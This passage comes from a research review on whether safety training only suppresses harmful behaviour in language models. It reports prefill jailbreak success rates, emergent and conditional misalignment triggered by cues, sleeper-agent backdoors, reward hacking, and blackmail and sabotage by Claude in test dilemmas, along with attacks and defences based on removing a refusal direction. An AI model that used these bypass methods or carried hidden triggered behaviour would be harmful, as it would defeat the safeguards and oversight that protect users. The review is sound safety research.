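| Model | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best single kind of opening, 5 attempts | All kinds, 115 attempts |
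|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 75% |

Repeated attempts alone were nearly enough to get harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1, but prefilling accounts for most of the success with the other models. Judges mistaking ordinary refusals for harmful answers can hardly explain the figures, because Qwen3-Next Thinking produced more than 20,000 answers without prefilling, and the judges agreed on a harmful one for only one request. The judges may still err more often on the odder text that follows a prefill. Struppek and colleagues read samples by hand and found a few false alarms and a few harmful answers the judges had missed. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were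 factually correct.

The middle column slightly overstates an adversary's success, since it reports the result for the kind of opening that worked best on each model, which an adversary doesn't know in advance. Across these six models, the most effective kind averaged 74%, while a general expression of willingness to help averaged under 20%. If safety training affected only the first few words, almost any opening that got past them should have worked. The low figure suggests that recent models fairly often refuse even after an opening that simply agrees to help, so their training extends somewhat further into the answer than that of the Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues studied.

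Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were less resistant. With all openings combined, the attack success rate rose from 70% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 84% for the 235-billion-parameter version.

Reasoning made more difference than size, at least in some models. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, and the researchers usually placed the prefill at the start of that chain. Several models then wrote the harmful material in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted this as a success, which is right for someone who runs the model themselves and can read everything it writes. On a service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

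GPT-OSS-120B mostly resisted openings placed in its reasoning, complying with 25% of requests with all kinds of opening combined. When the researchers made it skip the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, it complied with every request. Skipping the reasoning accounted for part of that increase, since even without a prefill it raised the success rate over 115 attempts from under 1% to 30%. The combination of skipping and prefilling also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 96% by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. That loss may not matter to an adversary who wants a recipe the model has memorised, but it would matter to one who needs the model to work something out.

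Openings tailored to a particular model did better still. The researchers wrote one for GPT-OSS-120B with little effort, and it reached 92% while lowering mathematical accuracy by only about 5 points. One for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the best single result from 32% to 55%, and a refinement took it to 84%. So even the most resistant model in the table is easy to break for someone willing to study it a little, though the older models didn't require that study.

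### Before and after post-training

The appendix to the same paper reports results for base models under the same attack, which most attack studies lack. It covers six sizes of Qwen3 and seven Llama 3 models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The table shows five of these pairs. Each figure is the share of the 179 requests that succeeded within five attempts. Figures with prefill use the best kind of opening, and those without it use the best group of five plain attempts. The post-trained Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning skipped, which makes them more like base models.

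| Model | Base, no prefill | Post-trained, no prefill | Base, prefilled | Post-trained, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.5% | 7.3% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.5% | 3.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3% | 64.2% | 60.9% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 36.3% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53.6% | 23.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

A comparison between the base and post-trained models has to hold the attack fixed. With a prefill, the base Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 93.3% of requests and the post-trained model to 88.8%. Comparing that 88.8% with the base model's 42.5% on plain requests would mix the effect of post-training with the effect of the prefill.

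When the attack is held fixed, the Qwen3 results match the thin-cover view's prediction. Post-training cut the success rate of plain requests nearly sixfold in the 8B version and more than eightfold in the 14B version, and prefilling brought it back to the base model's level or a little below. None of the six post-trained versions exceeded its base model on these requests. With reasoning switched on, the larger versions stayed well below their base models. The success rate was 55% for the 14B version, compared with 89% for its base model.

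When prefilled, all seven post-trained Llama models produced harmful answers more often than their base models, by 1 to 26 points, but this is weak evidence that suppressing harmful answers makes them easier to elicit. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 1B, whose post-trained version was also far more harmful on plain requests, so suppression didn't cause the increase. Instruction tuning probably did, because the judges looked for clear, usable help, which a small base model seldom gives on any subject. In the 405B pair, where post-training more than halved the success rate of plain requests, prefilling succeeded on only two more of the 179 requests after post-training than before.

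The result was the opposite on a second set of 313 requests, which covered disinformation, hate, fraud and other ordinary crimes as well as violence. When prefilled, the post-trained model scored lower than its base model in five of the seven pairs, and the three largest post-trained Llama models scored 5 to 8 points lower. Because the post-trained models' advantage depends on which requests the tester chose, it isn't good evidence that suppression made bad outputs easier to elicit.

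These data can't settle whether suppressing bad outputs makes them easier to elicit than before, because they don't separate safety training from instruction tuning. The two have opposite effects on the figures, so a small rise or fall could hide a larger effect of either. A base model also has no assistant's turn to prefill, and its results depend on how the tester lays out the request and the start of the answer. When all 115 attempts are combined, success rates are close to 100% for both models in nearly every pair, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The data do make a large effect unlikely. If suppression had made these models several times easier to exploit by writing the start of their answers, the post-trained versions would reach a given success rate in far fewer attempts than the base versions, but this pattern doesn't appear in the pairs where bad outputs did become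 rarer.

Struppek and colleagues also tested three models whose refusals other people had disabled by editing the weights. These models are a rough substitute for the missing comparison group because they keep their instruction tuning. Asked five times per request, with no opening supplied, the edited models gave harmful answers to 98% of requests for GPT-OSS-120B, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. With the best general opening, the unedited version of each model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than the edited one. Only the refined, tailored opening for Qwen3-Next Thinking did better than the edited model, at 84%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because editing the weights doesn't restore the model that existed before safety training and may damage other abilities.

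GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It preferred the prefilled version 87% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred the edited version 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen3-Next models. Prefilling therefore recovered only part of what the Qwen models could provide, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

### Why the opening has such a hold

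A prefilled model might comply because it fails to detect that the request is harmful, because the opening switches off some mechanism that safety training installed, or because it is simply continuing the text as it began. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tried to separate these explanations by looking inside the network. Kwon is an independent researcher, and most of the experiments use models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with some checks at 7 and 14 billion.

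Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's activations at the end of a request whether the request is harmful. One short prefill cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. The requests the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests it refused and 0.055 for harmless ones. The same pattern held in three other small models.

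Part of this result is guaranteed. As Kwon points out, a language model of this type processes text from left to right, so words in the answer can't alter the activations it computed for the request. The new finding is that those activations were strong to begin with, so the model hadn't mistaken the requests for harmless ones. With a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 requests but not the other 29, and it was more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores. The signal therefore does affect refusal, but a strong opening can outweigh it.

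Kwon next tested where in the response the opening takes effect by adding the activation pattern associated with harm back into the network while it was writing. Adding the pattern over the first half of the response restored refusal on 42% of requests, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength. However, the responses were only 18 tokens longer than the prefill, so "the first half" means the prefill and roughly the next seven tokens. The finding agrees with the earlier evidence of shallow training and shows that the decision to refuse isn't confined to a single opening word.

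Disturbing a model's activations can in itself make the model refuse, which could have misled a study without Kwon's controls. Replacing the activations at the start of the answer with those typical of harmful requests restored refusal in every case, but so did replacing them with those typical of harmless requests. A more specific change, copying in the difference between the model's own refusing and complying states, restored refusal on 74% of held-out requests, while a random change of the same size restored it on none.

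The experiment most relevant to the dispute tested attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words when it computes the next one. Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled words and, as a control, blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the text. In the safety-trained 1.5B model, blocking attention to the prefilled words cut the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18% and raised refusals from 3% to 24%. The control left the share of harmful answers at 50%.

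Kwon then did the same to the base version of the model, which has had no safety training.

| Base model | Harmful content, prefilled | Attention to the prefill blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base model depended on the opening to much the same degree as the safety-trained model. This is evidence against the idea that the opening works by disabling a safeguard or calling up an opposed character that safety training created, since the base model had neither. A model trained only to predict text continues a compliant opening with a compliant answer because such texts usually go on that way. The safety-trained model retains this tendency, and prefilling exploits it.

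Safety training did pull the model towards refusing, which is the opposite of what the Waluigi effect would lead us to expect. When Kwon blocked the opening's influence, the safety-trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusing words as the base model did. This explains why the safety-trained model then refused, while the base model mostly became incoherent.

The same figures provide a small direct test of whether suppressing bad outputs makes them easier to elicit than before. Under the same opening, the 1.5B base model produced harmful content 64% of the time and the safety-trained version 51%. At 7B, the rates were 68% and 16%. Instruction tuning should have made the trained versions better at giving usable instructions, so it can't explain their lower rates. For this opening and these models, suppression still offered some protection after the adversary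 had written the first words.

These results have several limitations. Blocking attention to the opening restored refusal on only about a quarter of requests, so the opening must also act in other ways. Kwon tested one of these, through the network's early processing of each word, and found it equally present in base models. In the 7B assistant, harmful content dropped again, but refusals did not clearly rise. Kwon ran the attention experiment on models of at most 7 billion parameters, whereas the largest in the FAR.AI study have hundreds of billions. None of Kwon's models was a reasoning model, where a long chain of thought can separate the opening from the final answer.

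### Who can still prefill

Prefilling began as a convenience for programmers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response*, a documentation page from 2025, recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling was already unavailable when a Claude model used extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning at length before answering.

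Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not support it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that a prefilled request returns an error on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models, including Sonnet 5, and the release notes warn of the same error on Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Among the older models, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still lists Haiku 4.5 as active, but Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire on November 30, 2026, and Anthropic gave notice of Opus 4.5's retirement a week earlier. The release notes give no reason for withdrawing prefilling. The spread of reasoning models, which never worked well with prefilling, may have been as much a reason as safety.

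Some newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, also reject any change to the temperature setting. Customers using these models can still ask the same thing many times, but have lost the other two kinds of control over output described in this section and the last.

Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported prefilling, and no developer can remove it from a model whose weights are public. A company that hosts a model can also screen requests before the model answers, and a prefill can't affect a check that sees only the request. Kwon's probe, used this way, caught every harmful request in the test set with no false alarms on ordinary ones, though its average score for harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.49 when they came from another source and were worded differently.

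## Bad behaviour that returns only under certain cues

Repeated sampling and prefilling push a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Some faults return with less effort, when a prompt happens to resemble the text from which the model learned them. Suppression may then have turned a general fault into a conditional one, which testers will miss if they never supply the right cue.

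Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without saying so. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is convenient for studying suppression because researchers know exactly which training data caused it and can check whether the cues that bring it back resemble that data.

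### Three remedies, tested with and without cues

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies that other researchers had proposed. The first two are diluting the bad data with good data and training the model on good behaviour afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds to the bad training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. Developers leave this instruction out when people use the model, in the hope that the model won't behave badly without it.

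The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 1 and had another model judge them. Then they asked the questions again with some feature of the bad training data added.

| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
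| Poisonous fish recipes as 20% of the data, GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code as 20% of the data, GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code as 20% of the data, GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Hitler persona with inoculation, GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

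In the recipe experiment, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. The cue was any mention of fish or the sea. The model answered acceptably when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These bad answers had nothing to do with cooking, so the model had learned more than a rule about recipes.

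The insecure-code mixtures are more worrying, because their good data was ordinary helpful conversation, which a developer would have to hand. The cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With the cue, the rate was 25.0% at that mixture and 22.3% when insecure code was only 20% of the data. Adding good conversation therefore removed almost all the misalignment on standard questions but hardly reduced it when the cue was present. On some questions, the rate with the cue was highest at an intermediate mixture, so a developer can't assume that less bad data is safer on every question.

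Later training on good behaviour worked much better than the paper's general conclusion suggests. After 10,000 good examples, the cue raised the rate of misaligned answers tenfold, but only to 0.41%, and the substantial rates came from two of the eight questions. With the same cue, the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, so the later training probably cut the rate under the cue by a factor of about 60. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers, so a trace of the misalignment remained.

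### How inoculation ties a fault to an instruction

The case for inoculation is that training changes a network more when the network predicted the example badly. The usual measure of this error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the example. If a model would write a piece of insecure code with a probability of 1%, the error is 4.6. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.1, so training should change the model's general character much less. However, the model still learns something with the instruction present, and what it learns may become tied to that instruction.

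An early example comes from a dataset by Betley and colleagues in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Models trained on it seemed not to become broadly misaligned. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with a note about class materials added to each standard question, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero when the same note was added. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

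They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction describing the assistant as malicious. Unsurprisingly, the same instruction later brought out bad behaviour. System prompts that described the assistant as truth-seeking, or as direct and honest, also did so, although they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

One dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, whose answers fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, a model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used that format. The researchers then inoculated ten copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, four of the ten never gave the name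 and three gave it at most 1% of the time. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%.

An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A likely reason is that an instruction and its negation share nearly all their words, and nothing in the training data taught the model that "never" should change its behaviour. An instruction to be funny when role-playing also brought the persona back at substantial rates, though some copies stayed at 0% and others reached 90%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar problem with inoculation instructions built around an invented token. Models often still showed misaligned behaviour when the instruction was negated or the token was replaced with English synonyms, though how much varied widely between training runs.

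Some inoculations leak less. When Dubiński and colleagues instead used an instruction to answer as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, the persona disappeared in every run and came back only under very similar wording. They warn against treating either result as typical.

### Predicting which prompts will work

If opposites can act as cues, a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will trigger bad behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better predictor in the model's activations. They fine-tuned two models from the Qwen2.5 family on five kinds of bad advice, including medical, legal and financial, with an inoculation instruction on every example. The 7-billion-parameter versions gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt and 48.1%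 of the time with the inoculation instruction. Other prompts produced rates in between.

For each of 18 system prompts *t*, the researchers recorded the activations *h*(*q*, *t*) at the last token before the model begins its answer to a question *q*. They took the average μ of the same activations over the inoculated training examples, and scored the prompt by

*a*(*t*) = average over *q* of cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), μ)

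The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a high score means that the prompt puts the model into nearly the state it was in during the bad training. The researchers used different questions to compute the score than to measure misbehaviour. They also tested a rival predictor, the similarity between the text of each prompt and that of the inoculation instruction. They measured this with a separate text-embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the passages have similar meanings.

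They ran the same comparison on a harmless habit, writing everything in capitals, which they had also trained in and inoculated against. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the rate at which the behaviour returned. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictor ranked the prompts in exactly the right order.

| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
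|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures probably arise because an instruction to avoid capitals is worded much like an instruction to use them, while a request to write like a town crier is worded differently but may well produce capitals.

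The figures for misaligned answers need more caution. Several of the 18 prompts openly ask for bad advice, which could produce both bad advice and a suspicious internal state even in a model with no suppressed fault. The researchers also chose the network layer at which their score predicted best, while the text measure involves no similar choice. They say that the results are correlations and don't show that the similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

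Computing the score requires the model's weights and either the training examples or the inoculation instruction. (A variant that compares each prompt with the instruction on the same question performed similarly.) A developer has all of these and could use the score to pick out suspicious prompts before sampling any answers, but a customer who can only send prompts could not compute it.

### Anthropic's 75 to 90%

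Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. Their models had learned reward hacking, or collecting the reward for a task without doing it properly, and this had made them more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

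The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation instruction, so their figure is comparable to the low rates that Dubiński and colleagues also found when no cue was present, and doesn't measure what happens when the cue returns.

Dubiński and colleagues still think that Anthropic's method may leave less conditional misalignment, and they tested two of the possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, whereas most of their own experiments used answers from elsewhere. They trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer that way. When another model had written the wrong answers, the instruction later produced misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate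 was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions had no effect. This fits the view that inoculation works by reducing training error, since a model already predicts its own answers well. They also found more conditional misalignment when the training data was less probable. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved substantially when trained on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing during training. Adding written reasoning to the training data cut the triggered rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning supplies an innocent explanation for each wrong answer. The reasoning itself accounts for only part of this drop, since the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers.

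Their remaining explanation, which they did not test, is that cheating on a coding task is less strongly associated with villainy than a Nazi persona is, so inoculation has less to hold back. They ran no reinforcement learning, and these experiments don't show how Anthropic's production models would respond to their own inoculation instructions.

Anthropic's work includes an example of conditional misalignment that was not caused by inoculation. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the reward-hacking models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools to carry out tasks. The cue was a kind of work that the safety training had not covered.

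### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to train the bad behaviour away. It survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour more effectively.

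Searching without knowing the trigger turns up inputs that resemble it, and each penalty for responding to one of them gives the model another example of what the trigger is not. This is the closest thing in the experimental record to the sharpened distinction that the Waluigi effect requires. An adversary who has the exact trigger can still elicit the behaviour as before, but one who is guessing can no longer rely on near misses.

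Later attempts to reproduce these persistent backdoors have had mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five backdoored models, built from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, that each repeated a hateful sentence whenever the trigger appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly stopped the behaviour in one of the five and failed on the others. Training the models to talk like pirates entirely or mostly stopped it in four. But when the researchers trained pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

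The replication contradicts the 2024 paper on some details. Distilling written reasoning into the backdoored model made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it made removal harder. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the 8-billion-parameter models. But *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that small models lose their backdoors easily, and that smaller ones, such as a half-billion-parameter Qwen, also respond less reliably to the trigger and more often to other text. How well bad behaviour tied to a cue survives seems to depend on training details that nobody yet understands.

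The Llama replication did not include adversarial training, so the most direct evidence on whether suppressing a bad behaviour makes its trigger more precise still comes from the 2024 experiments, where researchers deliberately put the trigger into the models.

### Training that covers more situations

If conditional faults come from gaps in safety training, broader training should reduce them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that it can in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Most of its safety training had consisted of chat without tools. They think that in the dilemmas, where it had tools, the model fell back on behaving as its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. The AI's name in the story was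 also a cue, as the model behaved noticeably worse when the story called the AI something other than Claude.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, all with acceptable endings. This only lowered the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like dilemmas, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked just as well. It also did better on a broad automated audit, where training on test-like dilemmas had brought little improvement. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also helped when combined with stories about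 admirable AIs, and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

A developer who trains only on cases like the test therefore gets a model that passes the test but behaves much as before elsewhere, which is how a conditional fault escapes notice. The other methods narrowed this gap, but the audits did not search for cues the way an adversary would. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which the model would still take harmful action.

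Other researchers have found that such training carries over less well. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of trading rules before training it as an assistant. When the later training examples were compatible with both the charter and profit, the model followed the charter over profit 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs had similar scores on more realistic tests. Both studies concern documents read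 before assistant training, not the advice dataset, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The post sets out research plans and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it comes from inside Anthropic, seven months after the encouraging results on ethical advice. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems aimed cyber exploits at real people. The remark fits the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly.

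### Easier to elicit, or harder to notice?

To compare a conditional fault with the general one it replaced, we need to know how hard each is to elicit with and without the cue. For GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code, we can use published rates to estimate roughly how many answers an adversary must sample, on average, to get a misaligned one. The first row uses rates of 20% and 65% from the original work on emergent misalignment, whose prompts may have differed somewhat from those in the later study.

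| GPT-4o trained on | Answers needed, no cue | Answers needed, coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 5 | 1.5 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | over 250 | 4.5 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | 1,000 or more | about 240 |

Both remedies increased the effort needed to elicit the bad behaviour, with or without the cue. Dilution increased it about fiftyfold for an adversary without the cue but only threefold for one who has it. Knowing the cue therefore gives a much larger advantage than before, although even an adversary who knows it needs more effort than before dilution.

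The Hitler persona is the exception, because inoculation did make it easier to elicit for an adversary who knows both the instruction and the answer format. With its inoculation instruction, the inoculated model gave the name nearly every time, against 31% for the model without inoculation. Someone who wants the name once therefore needs about two fewer attempts, but the chance of getting it ten times in a row rises from about 1 in 120,000 to near certainty. The 31% was measured without a system prompt. A better prompt might have raised it, but the researchers found no consistent increase when they tried the same set of instructions on models without inoculation.

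It did so, however, by training the model to produce the persona whenever the instruction was present, which is closer to teaching a command than to discouraging a behaviour. The effect on broader misconduct was slight, with 13% of answers misaligned when the instruction was present, compared with 11% for the model without inoculation. Joseph Bejjani, who tested inoculation on a small Llama model in 2026, found that the instructions that suppressed misalignment best were also the strongest triggers, but did not find that the triggered rate exceeded the rate without inoculation. The published insecure-code and bad-advice experiments compare inoculated models with models that never had the bad training, which can show that the fault persists but not that it became easier to elicit.

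The loss to the developer is clearer, because ordinary tests can easily miss the fault. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the cue and a quarter of the answers to those prompts are misaligned. A test of a thousand ordinary prompts then has about a 22% chance of producing even one bad answer, whereas a general fault at a rate of 20% would produce about 200. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester who doesn't know the bad training data could guess the cues. They suggest widening the standard tests as far as possible, though they aren't sure that this would reliably catch unknown cues. Their other suggestion is to use tools that start from the structure of the training data to reveal unintended behaviour.

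## Whether suppression leaves a marker an adversary can use

According to both the Waluigi effect and the alignment paradox, training against a behaviour leaves a marker inside the network that an adversary can find and reverse. This makes bad behaviour easier to elicit than before only if the marker was absent or weaker before the training, and if reversing it gives the adversary more than the earlier model would have given anyway.

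### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless ones, and took the difference:

*r* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that affects whether the model refuses a request. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction weakened refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Both changes require access to the model's internals, so an ordinary customer can't make them.

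A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to replies that a question is too vague, and found that these directions differ. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction therefore captures fairly well whether a model refuses, but not how it refuses.

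The refusal direction is also distinct from the model's representation of harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Removing the refusal direction thus differs from the attack in West and Aydin's paradox, in which an adversary reverses the model's sense of good and bad. Removal leaves that sense in place and only disconnects it from refusal.

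### Whether the direction predates safety training

In at least some models, the refusal direction existed before safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 blog post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled refusal in both the base and chat versions, and chat training had strengthened it. A direction taken from the chat model could switch refusal on or off in the base model. Arditi and colleagues also found signs of their refusal direction in base models.

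Some of this may be because recent base models were trained on internet text that includes chatbot transcripts, with refusals among them. The post's evidence pointed the other way for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. But transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, which also has older training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in the post's tests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained models have different refusal directions, and that the base model's direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained model.

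Safety training therefore seems to strengthen a signal that was partly there, and in some models to add to it. Further training mostly leaves the signal's direction unchanged. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applied several kinds of further safety training to models from four families that had already had supervised fine-tuning. It then steered the resulting models with the refusal direction from before that safety training. The old direction still worked after every method except one, which amplified the refusal direction during training. An adversary could keep using an old marker after such an update, but this doesn't show that the update made the marker more useful.

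### What the model becomes without it

Some figures suggest that removing the refusal direction can make a model more likely to give harmful answers than it was before it learned to refuse. In FAR.AI's study of prefilling, the three models that third parties had edited to remove refusals gave harmful answers to plain requests far more often than any of the study's base models quoted here.

These are different models, though, and only the edited ones had instruction tuning. The base models also refused some requests. If base models refuse about half of harmful requests, removing refusal altogether will make a chat model more compliant than an unedited base model, even if safety training gave the adversary nothing new to exploit. A fair comparison would make the same edit to both, which is feasible because the chat model's direction can also be used to switch off refusal in base models.

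Arditi and colleagues found that their edited models kept most of their other abilities but did worse on a test of truthfulness. The edits therefore did some damage beyond removing refusal, but they didn't bring out an opposed character.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open models with their predecessors and found almost no difference, on average, in how easily edits based on a refusal direction removed their refusals. If every round of safety training sharpened the marker, the newer models should have been easier to edit this way. The method of safety training may matter more than how recent it is. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models kept more of their refusals after a refusal-direction edit when developers had built safety into pretraining with filtered text, rewritten text and examples of refusal.

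### A defence that hides the marker

An adversary can compute the refusal direction because harmful and harmless requests produce different average activations. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to take that difference away. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan Chase, measure how far along the refusal direction each request lies, which gives a single number *p* per request. Separability is then

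*d* = (mean *p* of harmful − mean *p* of harmless)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

*d* is large when the means of the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the means were 2.13 apart and the typical spread was 0.39, so *d* was about 15. After INSEP training, the means were 0.09 apart and the spread was 1.33, so *d* was about 0.002.

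A developer could reach that value by making the model unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model would then stop refusing. At each step, INSEP finds the harmful and harmless requests that are currently easiest to tell apart and pulls their activations together. It therefore also trains the model to keep refusing what it refused before, keep answering what it answered before, and refuse even after a compliant opening.

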